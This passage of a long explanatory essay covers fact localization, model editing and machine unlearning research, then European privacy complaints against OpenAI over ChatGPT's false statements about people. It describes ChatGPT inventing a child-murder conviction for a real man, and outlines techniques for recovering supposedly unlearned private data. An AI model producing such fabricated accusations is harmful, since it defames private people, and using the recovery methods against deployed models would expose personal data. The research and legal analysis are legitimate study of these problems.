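If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Meng and colleagues had found that, averaged over many facts, tracing and editing both pointed to the middle layers. Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact.

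The strength of the tracing effect had almost no relationship to editing success. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

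Experiments also tested whether a fact's location matters more for erasing it than for replacing it, by lowering the probability of the true answer instead of raising that of a false one. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing a fact's location never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. These tests used older models and short English prompts, so larger models may behave differently.

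Hase and colleagues suggest that layers add information to a running total, so a change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually change. An edit in layer 6 can therefore hide a fact that later layers still supply, which may be enough for a person who wants a different answer but not for one who wants the data deleted.

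The experiment is evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single place, but not against the storage view as a whole, because GPT-J's correct answers still came from its weights. The experiment does weaken one argument for that view. ROME can insert falsehoods that a model never learned, so a successful edit proves that weights can hold a fact about a person, but not that they held that fact before the edit. GPT-J's original answer, "Trump", is therefore better evidence against the Hamburg regulator's position than the researchers' success in changing that answer.

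An edit can also leave evidence that it was made. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that ROME's column-and-row change makes a recognisable pattern in the matrix, and uses that pattern to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact changed. When anyone can download a model, they may therefore be able to tell that it contained something to correct.

### What deletion would mean

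Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most direct method, which researchers call the "gold standard", is to remove the data from the training text and train a new model from scratch. Under the GDPR, a company has one month to tell a person what it has done about a request, or three if the request is complex. Training a large model can take longer than that, and Nolte and colleagues note that the energy alone can cost several million dollars. A company could save money by collecting requests and acting on them when it next trains a model, but the old model would stay in use until then.

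Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that even retraining achieves less than the term "unlearning" suggests. The company must first find the data in training text that is not organized by person. A search for "Anna Berg" would return text about other people with that name and miss a review that mentions only "the woman who owns the bakery". The company would also have to decide whether to delete an article about the whole street because one paragraph is about her.

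Retraining a model without a person's data does not guarantee what the new model will output. Bogen and colleagues note that a model could still produce a removed telephone number because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. A model could also infer someone's state of health from details in the user's question and from data about similar people. Retraining guarantees only that the data was left out of the new model's training, so it answers a complaint about unlawful use of data better than a complaint about a damaging answer.

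Some methods reduce the retraining needed to remove selected data, for example by preparing the training process in advance. They do not work on models trained without such preparation, and they remain expensive for large language models. Most methods now called unlearning instead suppress an answer, by adjusting the finished model or filtering its output. Bogen and colleagues argue that neither removal nor suppression can substitute for the other. A filter may require the company to keep the information it is supposed to block.

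Suppression may still be enough for some legal claims. Bogen and colleagues compare it with the EU Court of Justice's 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, under which Google had to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name in EU countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The comparison only partly helps chatbot companies, because a search engine links to pages that others published, whereas a model's answer has no other publisher.

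### Forgetting 200 invented authors

The most widely used test of unlearning is *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained two models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. They chose obscure invented people because they expected erasure requests to come mainly from private individuals who appear in few documents.

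For comparison, they also trained models on only the authors to be kept. Refusing to answer does not show that a model has forgotten an author, so they measured how much it still favoured the truth:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

They adjusted each probability for the length of the answer. They then used a statistical test to estimate how likely the observed difference between the two models' ratios would be if unlearning had worked perfectly. A result below 0.05 means the test detected a difference between the models, so the model has not properly forgotten. A higher result is encouraging but does not prove the models are the same.

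Four standard methods failed to make models forget invented authors. Some made the right answers less likely, and another trained the model to reply that it did not know. With only two authors to forget, the larger model, Llama-2-7B, never scored above 0.01 on the test of forgetting. With 10 or 20 authors, some versions passed the test but became useless for other questions. One answered a question about an invented author's plans with "running running running". The damage was also greater on subjects more similar to the forgotten authors. In one detailed example, answers about the remaining invented authors worsened most, answers about real authors worsened less, and general knowledge hardly changed.

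Later methods score much better. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 20 authors, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method scored 77.0% for forgetting and 71.8% for keeping other abilities, compared with 1.9% and 54.4% for a method that makes the right answers less likely while trying to protect the rest. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.970 out of 1 for forgetting two authors, compared with 0.828 for the next best method and 0.22 to 0.64 for older ones. The two papers score forgetting differently, so their figures cannot be compared. Both sets of figures describe how the models answer questions, which is only part of what erasure requires.

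### How deleted facts come back

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for deleted data inside two models. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, trained the models to repeat all the details perfectly, and then applied five unlearning methods to some of those details.

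Several of these methods work by lowering the probability of the right answer. They can push it so low that the true character becomes the least probable letter or digit of all. The researchers exploited this by choosing, at each step, the character that the model rated least likely:

next character = the letter or digit v with the smallest P(v | question, characters so far)

One method made a model produce nonsense when asked for a postcode, which gave it a perfect score for forgetting. Reading the probabilities backwards recovered nearly 97% of the postcode data. The sample was tiny, with five people's postcodes and four wordings of each question, but the control is persuasive because the same treatment recovered nothing from a model that had never seen the data.

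A method that teaches the model to say "I don't know" was even easier to defeat. When the researchers allowed only possible birth years as answers and took the most probable one, the forgetting score fell from 82% to 3%. The method had taught the model to decline to answer but had not removed the birth years. A gentler method resisted this approach better, but a wider search still found postcodes closer to the true ones than random guesses were.

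These attacks need access to the model's probabilities and some knowledge of what the company tried to delete. An ordinary chatbot user has neither, but users of open-weight models can obtain the probabilities. The company can too, and the means available to it also count under the European Data Protection Board's test for whether a model is anonymous.

Compression can also restore deleted facts. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, and the rounding can undo the small changes that unlearning made. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression partly restored deleted general knowledge. In their own tests on private details, compression restored little by itself but more when combined with their other techniques.

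*UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that further training undid unlearning far more effectively than clever prompts did. Despite its high score, BLADE's unlearning also weakened after one round of training on the deleted questions. Any model will learn a fact from text that states it, so these tests need to show whether the "unlearned" model learns the fact faster than a model that never had it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reported that the facts returned rapidly with several older methods, and that its own method resisted this better but still fell short of retraining.

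The result of this test depends on the training text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared training on the deleted data, on data the model was meant to keep, and on both. A model could look robust after training on only the data it was meant to keep, but return most of the deleted content after training on both. A company that reported only the mildest of these tests would give a false impression of success.

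### Whether deletion reaches the right weights

The experiments so far could not show whether unlearning had changed the weights that held the data, because nobody knew which weights those were. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the weights in advance. They further trained models with one and seven billion weights on details of six groups of invented people. Each group's data could change only its own 5% of the weights the researchers had set aside.

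The researchers then tested three leading unlearning methods and scored how well each one's changes targeted the weights that held the deleted data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, while a method that was given the location of those weights scored 0.915. The best of the three still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the informed method.

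Next, the researchers trained the models to answer questions about other people's details and asked each model 200 times for the deleted details. The models produced many of the deleted email addresses after two of the leading methods, fewer after the third, and fewest after the informed method. Because this training did not include the deleted addresses, the result is stronger evidence of incomplete deletion than a test that retrains on the deleted data. But for telephone numbers and other numerical details, the best leading method prevented recovery as well as the informed one did.

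Together with Hase's experiment, this suggests that where a fact is stored matters little for changing an answer but more for removing the information permanently. The evidence comes from models that the researchers built to keep each group's data in known places, which ordinary training does not do. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start. A company might one day be able to delete a group's data from such a model with some precision, but this would not help with models already in use.

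### What a company could truthfully tell Anna Berg

Testing a model's answers alone cannot prove that a fact has been deleted. Hu and colleagues argue that an auditor must inspect the model itself, and Maini and colleagues cite work showing that in some situations even a complete record of training is not enough to verify unlearning. The strongest evidence a company can offer is usually about its procedure, such as records of which documents it removed before training a new model.

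Anna Berg also has to list what she wants removed, but she cannot see what the model has memorized. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that her list may omit memorized details, which then stay in the model. It may also include details the model never learned, and trying to remove those damages the model for no benefit. How well an erasure request works therefore depends on how well her data was identified beforehand.

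| What the company could say | What it must have done | What it still could not promise |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot no longer gives this answer to the questions we tried." | Added a filter or changed the weights, then tested many wordings, including questions without her name | That no other question produces the answer |
| "We have changed the weights to make this answer unlikely." | Edited the model or used an unlearning method, then checked its answers about other people | That the information is gone, or that further training will not bring it back |
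| "We trained our new model without the documents about you that we found." | Searched the training text, removed the documents and retrained | That it found every document, or that the new model will not guess |
| "We found no sign that the model learned this about you." | Compared its answers and probabilities for her with those for invented people | That the weights contain nothing about her |

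A company that had only edited its model or applied a current unlearning method would mislead a person by telling her, "We have deleted your data from the model." The statement would be closer to the truth if the company had retrained the model and explained how it had searched for her data.

The right response to the invented conviction depends on where the claim came from. If the model learned it from a web page, the company can leave out or correct the page before training the next model. If the model made it up, there is nothing to delete, and a model retrained without any page about her might decline to answer or invent another offence. In that case, she would do better to ask the company to block the accusation or train the model to decline such questions, and to repeat its tests whenever it updates the model.

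## The Norwegian man ChatGPT called a murderer

Anna Berg's invented conviction resembles a real case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was to find out whether it had any information about him. ChatGPT generated a story in which two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family's home in December 2020. In the story, a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this happened, and nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime.

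On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. The case raises the question of whether the GDPR's accuracy principle covers a sentence that software generated on the spot and nobody collected. The answer is unclear, and the dispute about weights does not settle it.

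### True details in a false story

The story also contained true details. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb says the age gap in the answer is "eerily similar" to his sons' real age gap. These matches don't show that the model held information about his family, because it could have produced the answer without any.

| Detail in the answer | Compared with the facts | How a model could produce it without information about Holmen |
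|---|---|---|
| He is Norwegian | True | His name is recognisably Norwegian |
| His home is in Trondheim | True of his home town | Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities |
| He has three sons | True | A lucky guess |
| Two of the boys are three years apart | Close to the truth | This is a common gap between siblings |
| He murdered two sons and tried to murder the third | False | "Who is…?" suggests someone known for something, and crimes make people known |
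| He received 21 years in prison | False | This is the ordinary maximum sentence in Norway |

A rough calculation shows how surprising the match is. About 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim. Suppose that one father in five has exactly three children, and that one in eight of those families has only boys. The share of Norwegian fathers who would fit the story is then:

0.04 × 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.001

Even at odds of one in 1,000, chance alone could produce a few cases like Holmen's, because a great many people look themselves up, and those whose false stories include true details have more reason to complain than those whose stories are wrong throughout. The age gap makes coincidence less likely, but noyb blacked out the real figure, so outsiders cannot work out by how much.

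VISCHER's test of varying the question would help here, but noyb documented only one answer. Its complaint also leaves open whether Holmen had mentioned his family in earlier chats, which the service might have saved.

The true details are therefore only weak evidence for the storage view. The model may have learned Holmen's home town from a web page and guessed the rest. It may also have attached another person's murder case to his name, in which case the accusation came from stored information. A news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre suggests that a gap in the data made the model more likely to invent details. That would fit the experiments in which a partly familiar name suppressed a model's default apology.

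The true details matter more for the law. They make it hard for a company to argue that the story is not information about Holmen but about an imaginary murderer who shares his name. The murderer also has Holmen's home town and three sons, so a neighbour who read the story would have little doubt whom it described.

### What noyb asked for

Holmen first complained to OpenAI, which sent him a template reply. noyb then asked Datatilsynet to order the company to delete the answer and to fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about him. noyb also asked Datatilsynet to restrict the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

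OpenAI responded publicly that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT now searches the internet when someone asks who a person is, and so no longer describes Holmen as a murderer. Searching does not change the model's weights, so the improvement does not show whether the accusation was ever in them, or what the model would generate about Holmen without searching.

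noyb fears that the false story remains in the system. It points out that OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so the answer could have become training data for a later model. That is possible, but a single conversation is unlikely to leave much trace, because memorization depends heavily on repetition. The publicity may matter more. Fortune (2025) and many other outlets repeated the accusation in order to report that it was false, so far more text now links Holmen's name with the murder of his children than before he complained. A model trained on those articles should learn that the story was an invention, but it might learn only the association.

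noyb's request for fine-tuning fits poorly with its other arguments. noyb lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli objects to companies that hide false information from users while still processing it internally. noyb also argues that Holmen cannot be sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Yet the unlearning experiments showed that fine-tuning often hides information without removing it from the model. This hardly matters if the model made up the conviction, but if it learned the accusation from a document, noyb has asked for too little.

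### The earlier complaint about a birthday

noyb had filed its first complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes the complainant only as a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Reports by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, and Fortune (2024) identify him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems, whose birthday VISCHER also used in its test.

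OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that correction was impossible. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data it processed, its sources or its recipients. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024, and OpenAI answered the access request in June, though noyb considers the reply incomplete.

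Blocking Schrems's name would hide a great deal of accurate text about him, including text about his court cases, along with the wrong birthday. Holmen would lose almost nothing from a block, because he has no public role. Correction suits Schrems better than Holmen, because Schrems's real birthday could replace the wrong one, while Holmen, like Anna Berg, has no real conviction to replace the false one.

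OpenAI's general policy ignores this difference. In May 2024, a taskforce of European regulators, set up by the EDPB to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT, reported that OpenAI suggests users request erasure when correction is not feasible, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Someone like Schrems would have to choose between leaving his birthday wrong and having his data erased from ChatGPT.

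noyb objects that blocking leaves the false information in the system, and that the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to shared data. It is right about the GDPR, but the objection assumes that the system holds a wrong date. In VISCHER's test, GPT-4o appeared to guess the day, so its weights probably held no single wrong birthday that anyone could correct. This does not refute noyb, because OpenAI released GPT-4o two weeks after the complaint and the earlier model may have behaved differently.

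### Both complaints go to Ireland

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company, OpenAI OpCo, as the respondent. noyb argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the model, citing a LinkedIn search that found only 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer success.

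The argument has not kept the case out of Ireland. The most recent entry in noyb's log for Holmen's complaint, from June 2025, lists the DPC as lead authority. The Schrems complaint had also gone to Ireland. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. The case table in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed the Schrems complaint as pending in autumn 2026, two years and five months after filing. Holmen's was still pending in late 2026, after one year and eight months.

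The DPC has closed a related complaint that began in June 2023, when a Dutch user asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that it does not link its training data to particular identities and has no index like a search engine's. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It did not find the user's email address, and it promised to filter the user's verified personal data out of future training. The DPC treated the complaint as resolved after the user did not respond to a final inquiry.

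The user had not complained about a false answer, so the outcome doesn't resolve any question about accuracy. It does suggest that a settlement might offer Holmen a search for his email address and a promise about future training. Neither would help against an accusation that isn't in any training document.

Among the other European authorities, only Italy's, which fined OpenAI, had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period when the Cross-Border Data Forum reviewed the record.

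Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities published *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* on 6 May 2026. They found that OpenAI had collected more personal information than necessary and had done too little about factual errors, according to iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Got Caught Collecting Too Much Data on Canadians* (2026). OpenAI made it easier for Canadians to find, correct or delete their information, and the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, considered the complaint justified but resolved. The findings apply Canadian law and do not bind the DPC, but they make OpenAI's 2024 position that it could not correct data harder to defend, although a "correction" may in practice be a filter.

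### The Austrian Post rulings

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR does not mention how a company obtained its data, so Holmen must first show that a newly generated sentence about him is personal data even though it is false. Austrian courts answered a similar question in cases involving Österreichische Post, the country's postal company, which also sells addresses to advertisers.

From 2017 the company estimated the political leanings of the entire Austrian population. Polling institutes asked anonymous respondents about their interest in election advertising, age, education, income and place of residence. The company used the answers and regional election results to calculate how likely each marketing group was to be interested in advertising from five parties. It then assigned every person to a group and gave them the group's values, from "very low" to "very high". It did not ask anyone for consent,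 and it sold the data to political parties.

The company argued that the values described anonymous groups and were at most guesses about individuals. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, rejected this in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021). It held that statements of probability about an identified person are personal data, whether or not they are true. The decisive fact was that the company had attached each estimate to a named individual. The court agreed with an earlier judgment of Austria's Supreme Court against the same company, and found the answer too clear to need consulting the EU Court of Justice. In a later case on marketing data, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2024) recorded that the lower court had applied the same rule.

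Under this rule, ChatGPT's answer about Holmen is personal data because it attached a murder conviction to his full name. This holds even though the claim was false, and regardless of how the answer was calculated.

The rulings do not settle whether the weights are personal data. The Post had compared its values to an election analysis, which lets anyone who knows where a voter lives infer that voter's likely preference. The court replied that such an analysis normally makes no statement about any individual, and noted that the case did not concern the survey data and group statistics behind the values. OpenAI could argue that its weights resemble those statistics. Critics of the Danish authority's comparison with a statistical report would reply, as they did to that comparison, that users can ask a model about a particular person by name.

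In the Post litigation, the authority objected that the values revealed political opinions, which Article 9 of the GDPR specially protects. Nobody asked the company to correct a score, so the case was not about accuracy. Holmen has the stronger case on that point, because a "high" affinity for a party can be a correct statistic about someone who votes for another party. ChatGPT also calculates probabilities, but Holmen saw only an unqualified statement that a court had convicted him of murder.

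The Austrian court's reasoning on Article 9 may also help him. The court held that suspected political opinions need the same protection as real ones because they expose people to the same discrimination. The same reasoning could extend to Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions, since someone can lose a job over an invented conviction as easily as over a real one. noyb did not rely on Article 10, so the DPC may never consider the point.

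### What counts as accurate for a chatbot

Even if ChatGPT's answer is personal data, its accuracy under the GDPR depends on "the purposes for which" the company processes it. noyb's complaint quotes the duty to take every reasonable step against inaccurate data but omits those words, which are probably OpenAI's best defence. Nowak's wrong examination answers were accurate for their purpose, and OpenAI could similarly argue that a plausible falsehood serves the purpose of a program that generates plausible text.

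The European taskforce gave this argument some support. Law firm William Fry's summary, *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, says the taskforce distinguished the data that goes into ChatGPT from the data that comes out. For the output, the taskforce said the purpose was to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it added that users are likely to take the answers as accurate, including answers about individuals, and insisted that the accuracy principle applies. iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* describes these preliminary views as a "common denominator" among national authorities that were still investigating.

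The argument from purpose is weak in Holmen's case. He asked a factual question, and answering it was not training. If he had asked for a crime story about a villain with his name, the purpose would have been fiction and OpenAI's position would be much stronger. OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search the web for people, which also weakens the argument, because there is little reason to do this except to inform the user correctly. OpenAI could reply that only the new version has this purpose, but the old one also answered users who asked who somebody was.

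OpenAI can also argue that its warnings change the purpose by making each answer a lead for the user to check. On its help pages, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may sound confident when it is wrong, and encourages users to verify important information. The taskforce wanted companies to give such warnings, but considered them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports. A warning may change how much a reader trusts the text, but the accuracy principle concerns what the company does with the data.

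A general warning would have done little for Holmen. Such a warning does not identify the false sentences, and the answer included a claim of wide media coverage, which suggests that reliable sources exist. A careful reader would search for the case and find nothing, but Holmen is worried about people who believe there is "no smoke without fire". Warnings are still relevant to how serious a breach is and how large a fine should be, and they matter more in defamation law.

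### Whether anything is left to correct

The hardest argument for noyb to answer is that a one-off output leaves nothing to rectify. The false story appeared on one man's screen, and ChatGPT no longer produces it. A duty to erase or rectify inaccurate data seems to apply only to data that still exists. The conversation was still available under a permanent link when noyb filed the complaint, but deleting it is easy and would not stop the model from accusing Holmen again.

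The Austrian Post had also deleted its data before the courts ruled. The lower court therefore lifted the order to delete the party affinities, but it kept a ban on processing such data for address trading and direct marketing without consent. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof upheld the ban, reasoning that a deletion order removes the results of unlawful processing, while a ban prevents more of it. In a later case, *TE Vwgh Beschluss 2022/10/19 Ro 2021/04/0023* (2022), it left in place a finding that the Post had violated one person's right to secrecy, although the data was gone.

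By the same logic, a regulator could find that OpenAI breached the accuracy principle when ChatGPT generated the answer, and order measures to prevent a repeat, without identifying a stored entry to correct. noyb made this easier by basing its complaint only on that principle, Article 5(1)(d). The right to rectification in Article 16 is hard to apply to a sentence that no longer exists, but the accuracy principle applied when ChatGPT generated it.

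The Austrian cases have limits as a precedent. The finding about past conduct concerned a right to secrecy, which the lower court contrasted with the rights of access and erasure. A court might treat a claim about accuracy like a secrecy claim or like an access or erasure claim. The lower court justified the ban partly on the ground that the Post still considered its processing lawful, but OpenAI can answer that it had already changed ChatGPT before noyb complained. An Austrian ruling also does not bind the DPC.

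If the DPC accepts that the duty applies, it will have to decide which steps were reasonable. OpenAI could have trained the model to decline questions about unfamiliar names, blocked unsourced criminal accusations against private people, or made ChatGPT search before answering. OpenAI later added search, so that step was feasible at some point, though perhaps not when Holmen asked his question. The template reply will be harder to defend, because by then the company knew about a specific false accusation against a named man.

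## The Italian case against OpenAI, and the names ChatGPT would not say

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, accused OpenAI of generating false information about people a year before noyb made the same accusation. It blocked ChatGPT in 2023, let it return on conditions, and fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026, but neither the Garante nor the court decided whether false statements about people breach the GDPR's accuracy principle. OpenAI still had to respond to people who complained, and one of its remedies was to stop ChatGPT from writing a person's name.

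### The block and the conditions for lifting it

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company suspended ChatGPT there (PPC Land, 2026). The leak prompted the investigation, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, did not check users' ages, and gave out information about people that did not always match the facts.

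The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for lifting the block. The third, on false statements, required OpenAI to offer a tool on its website for people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT. They could use it to have data about them corrected if ChatGPT had processed it inaccurately while generating text, or to have their personal data erased if current technology made correction impossible.

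That order of preference suits a database, where a company that cannot establish the right entry can still delete the wrong one. In a language model, information is usually harder to erase than to correct. The editing and unlearning experiments showed that researchers can change an answer far more easily than they can remove the information behind it. The condition is therefore workable for a model already in use only if "erasure" includes blocking a statement in ChatGPT's answers, and the Garante did not explain whether it does.

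OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. On correction, the company said only that its research was continuing. Meanwhile, people could write to a dedicated email address or use the form for objections and erasure.

### What Decision 755 says about accuracy

The Garante formally charged OpenAI in January 2024 and imposed the fine in Decision 755, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which it published that December. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the leak, identified a legal basis for training before ChatGPT's launch, given people enough information, checked users' ages, or run an agreed publicity campaign. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, puts the fine at 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian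 media.

The Garante did not find a breach of the accuracy principle. Chiara's introduction includes Article 5(1)(d) among the breaches, but the Garante's own list does not, and Chiara's later discussion explains why. The Garante had charged OpenAI under that article because ChatGPT was generating inaccurate outputs on 30 March 2023. It then reasoned as follows:

1. It adopted the European taskforce's view that warnings help with transparency but do not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle.
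2. OpenAI had introduced measures against false answers, but they were still developing, and the legal question was far from resolved.
3. The alleged breach was therefore a continuing one. It was still going on when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its European establishment on 15 February 2024.
4. From that date, only the DPC could deal with a continuing breach, so the Garante sent it the file.

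The Garante thus made no finding either way on whether OpenAI had met the accuracy requirement. It treated that requirement as applying to ChatGPT's outputs, and described the issue as the inaccuracy of personal data in them. It considered the model only as a place where OpenAI could prevent errors, for instance by removing unreliable websites from the training text or teaching the model to refuse questions about private matters. It did not say whether the weights contain personal data, and the charge did not depend on this.

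The Garante called the breach "continuing" but did not spell out what that implies. A false sentence is complete as soon as ChatGPT has written it, so what continues must be the service's tendency to generate such sentences. That would help Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because OpenAI could not end the breach merely by showing that the murder story had disappeared. But if the charge concerns a general tendency, OpenAI can respond with averages, as it did when it cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the main services, though a low average does little for a man whom ChatGPT has called a murderer.

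OpenAI also argued that nobody should rely on ChatGPT as an accurate source, and that the company improves its accuracy only because this makes its answers more useful. The second claim weakens OpenAI's argument from purpose, because more accurate answers are more useful mainly to people who want to find things out.

### The annulment in Rome

OpenAI challenged the fine and the campaign on ten grounds. None concerned the accuracy principle, since the Garante had found no breach of it. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled Decision 755 on 18 March 2026, in judgment 4153/2026, on the first ground alone, that the Garante had lost jurisdiction before it decided the case.

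The dispute was about which authority handles a case when a company sets up in the EU halfway through an investigation. In a 2019 opinion, the EDPB said that a pending case moves to the authority of the country where the company establishes itself, unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, and that OpenAI had completed the five breaches behind the fine before February 2024. It relied on a passage in which the EDPB said that its questions "mainly" concerned continuing breaches.

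The judge, Damiana Colla, drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that "mainly" implies that the opinion covers other breaches too. Colla added that jurisdiction cannot depend on whether a breach has ended, since a court would then have to examine the merits to decide which authority could examine them. Other European authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Colla decided the case on jurisdiction and did not consider the other nine grounds.

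The annulment made little difference to the accuracy question, because the Garante had already sent that charge to Ireland. By the court's reasoning, it should have sent the whole case there. The judgment also did not annul the April 2023 conditions, including the one on correction and erasure.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, by the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026), criticises the ruling because it may leave some breaches with no regulator. The court explained why the Garante lost jurisdiction, but not how Ireland could gain it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country a month before the first fine, every pending case would have to move there, yet that country's authority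 might have no power over what DeepSeek had done elsewhere. They suggest the EU Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

Their complaint that the court ignored the difference between finished and continuing breaches is a little too strong, because the judge considered the Garante's argument for that distinction and rejected it. But the gap they describe is real. It matters less for accuracy if the Garante was right that the breach continued. Still, someone whom ChatGPT falsely accused only in early 2023 could fall into the gap if a regulator treated that accusation as a finished breach.

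The Garante told the press that it would need the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Those reasons became public on 28 May 2026. On its website, the Garante describes Decision 755 as "temporarily removed", wording that is compatible with an appeal, without saying whether it will file one.

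The DPC is now responsible for the accuracy charge and is also handling the two noyb complaints. PPC Land points out that the Rome court did not address whether or when the DPC will pursue the merits. The DPC has acted quickly on AI before, though in a case about training data rather than false statements. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

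### How OpenAI handles a request

OpenAI described its procedures to the Garante in November 2023 and at a hearing in April 2024. Someone who finds a false statement about themselves writes to a dedicated email address. OpenAI then tries to correct the error by training the model further. If this fails because of the model's technical complexity, the company prevents the person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

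A person who wants data removed fills in an online form and gives reasons, and a team weighs the request against any competing rights. If OpenAI agrees, ChatGPT stops returning the data, and the company filters it out of the text it uses to train later models. The existing model's weights do not change. OpenAI has also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people who are not public figures.

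OpenAI told the Garante that its model is not based on a database but consists of strings of numbers and code, and that personal data should be considered "dematerialised" once software has cut it into tokens. This is essentially the Hamburg argument, and it has the same weakness. It also fits poorly with the removal procedure, because if tokenisation really eliminated personal data, there would be little reason to keep that data out of the next model's training text. OpenAI could reply that removal is only meant to make an unwanted answer less likely, regardless of the weights' legal status.

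OpenAI also said that its model learns only from information that appears several times on the web, which would protect most private people. This claim is hard to accept without evidence, given what researchers extracted from GPT-2.

These descriptions are from 2023 and 2024, before the changes that OpenAI made for Canadian users.

### Six names

On 26 November 2024, about three weeks after the Garante adopted Decision 755, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer", according to the AI Incident Database. Users saw what blocking could look like when the chatbot stopped with an error message and ended the conversation. 404 Media reported that it also failed when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

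In that test, the user had not typed the name in its normal order, so the software probably reacted when the model began to write it. The model could still produce the name, but an output filter stopped the answer. Willison, in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, adds that the block did not affect the API, the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

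Users found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Guido Scorza, Jonathan Zittrain and David Faber. Three of these men had publicly raised problems with ChatGPT:

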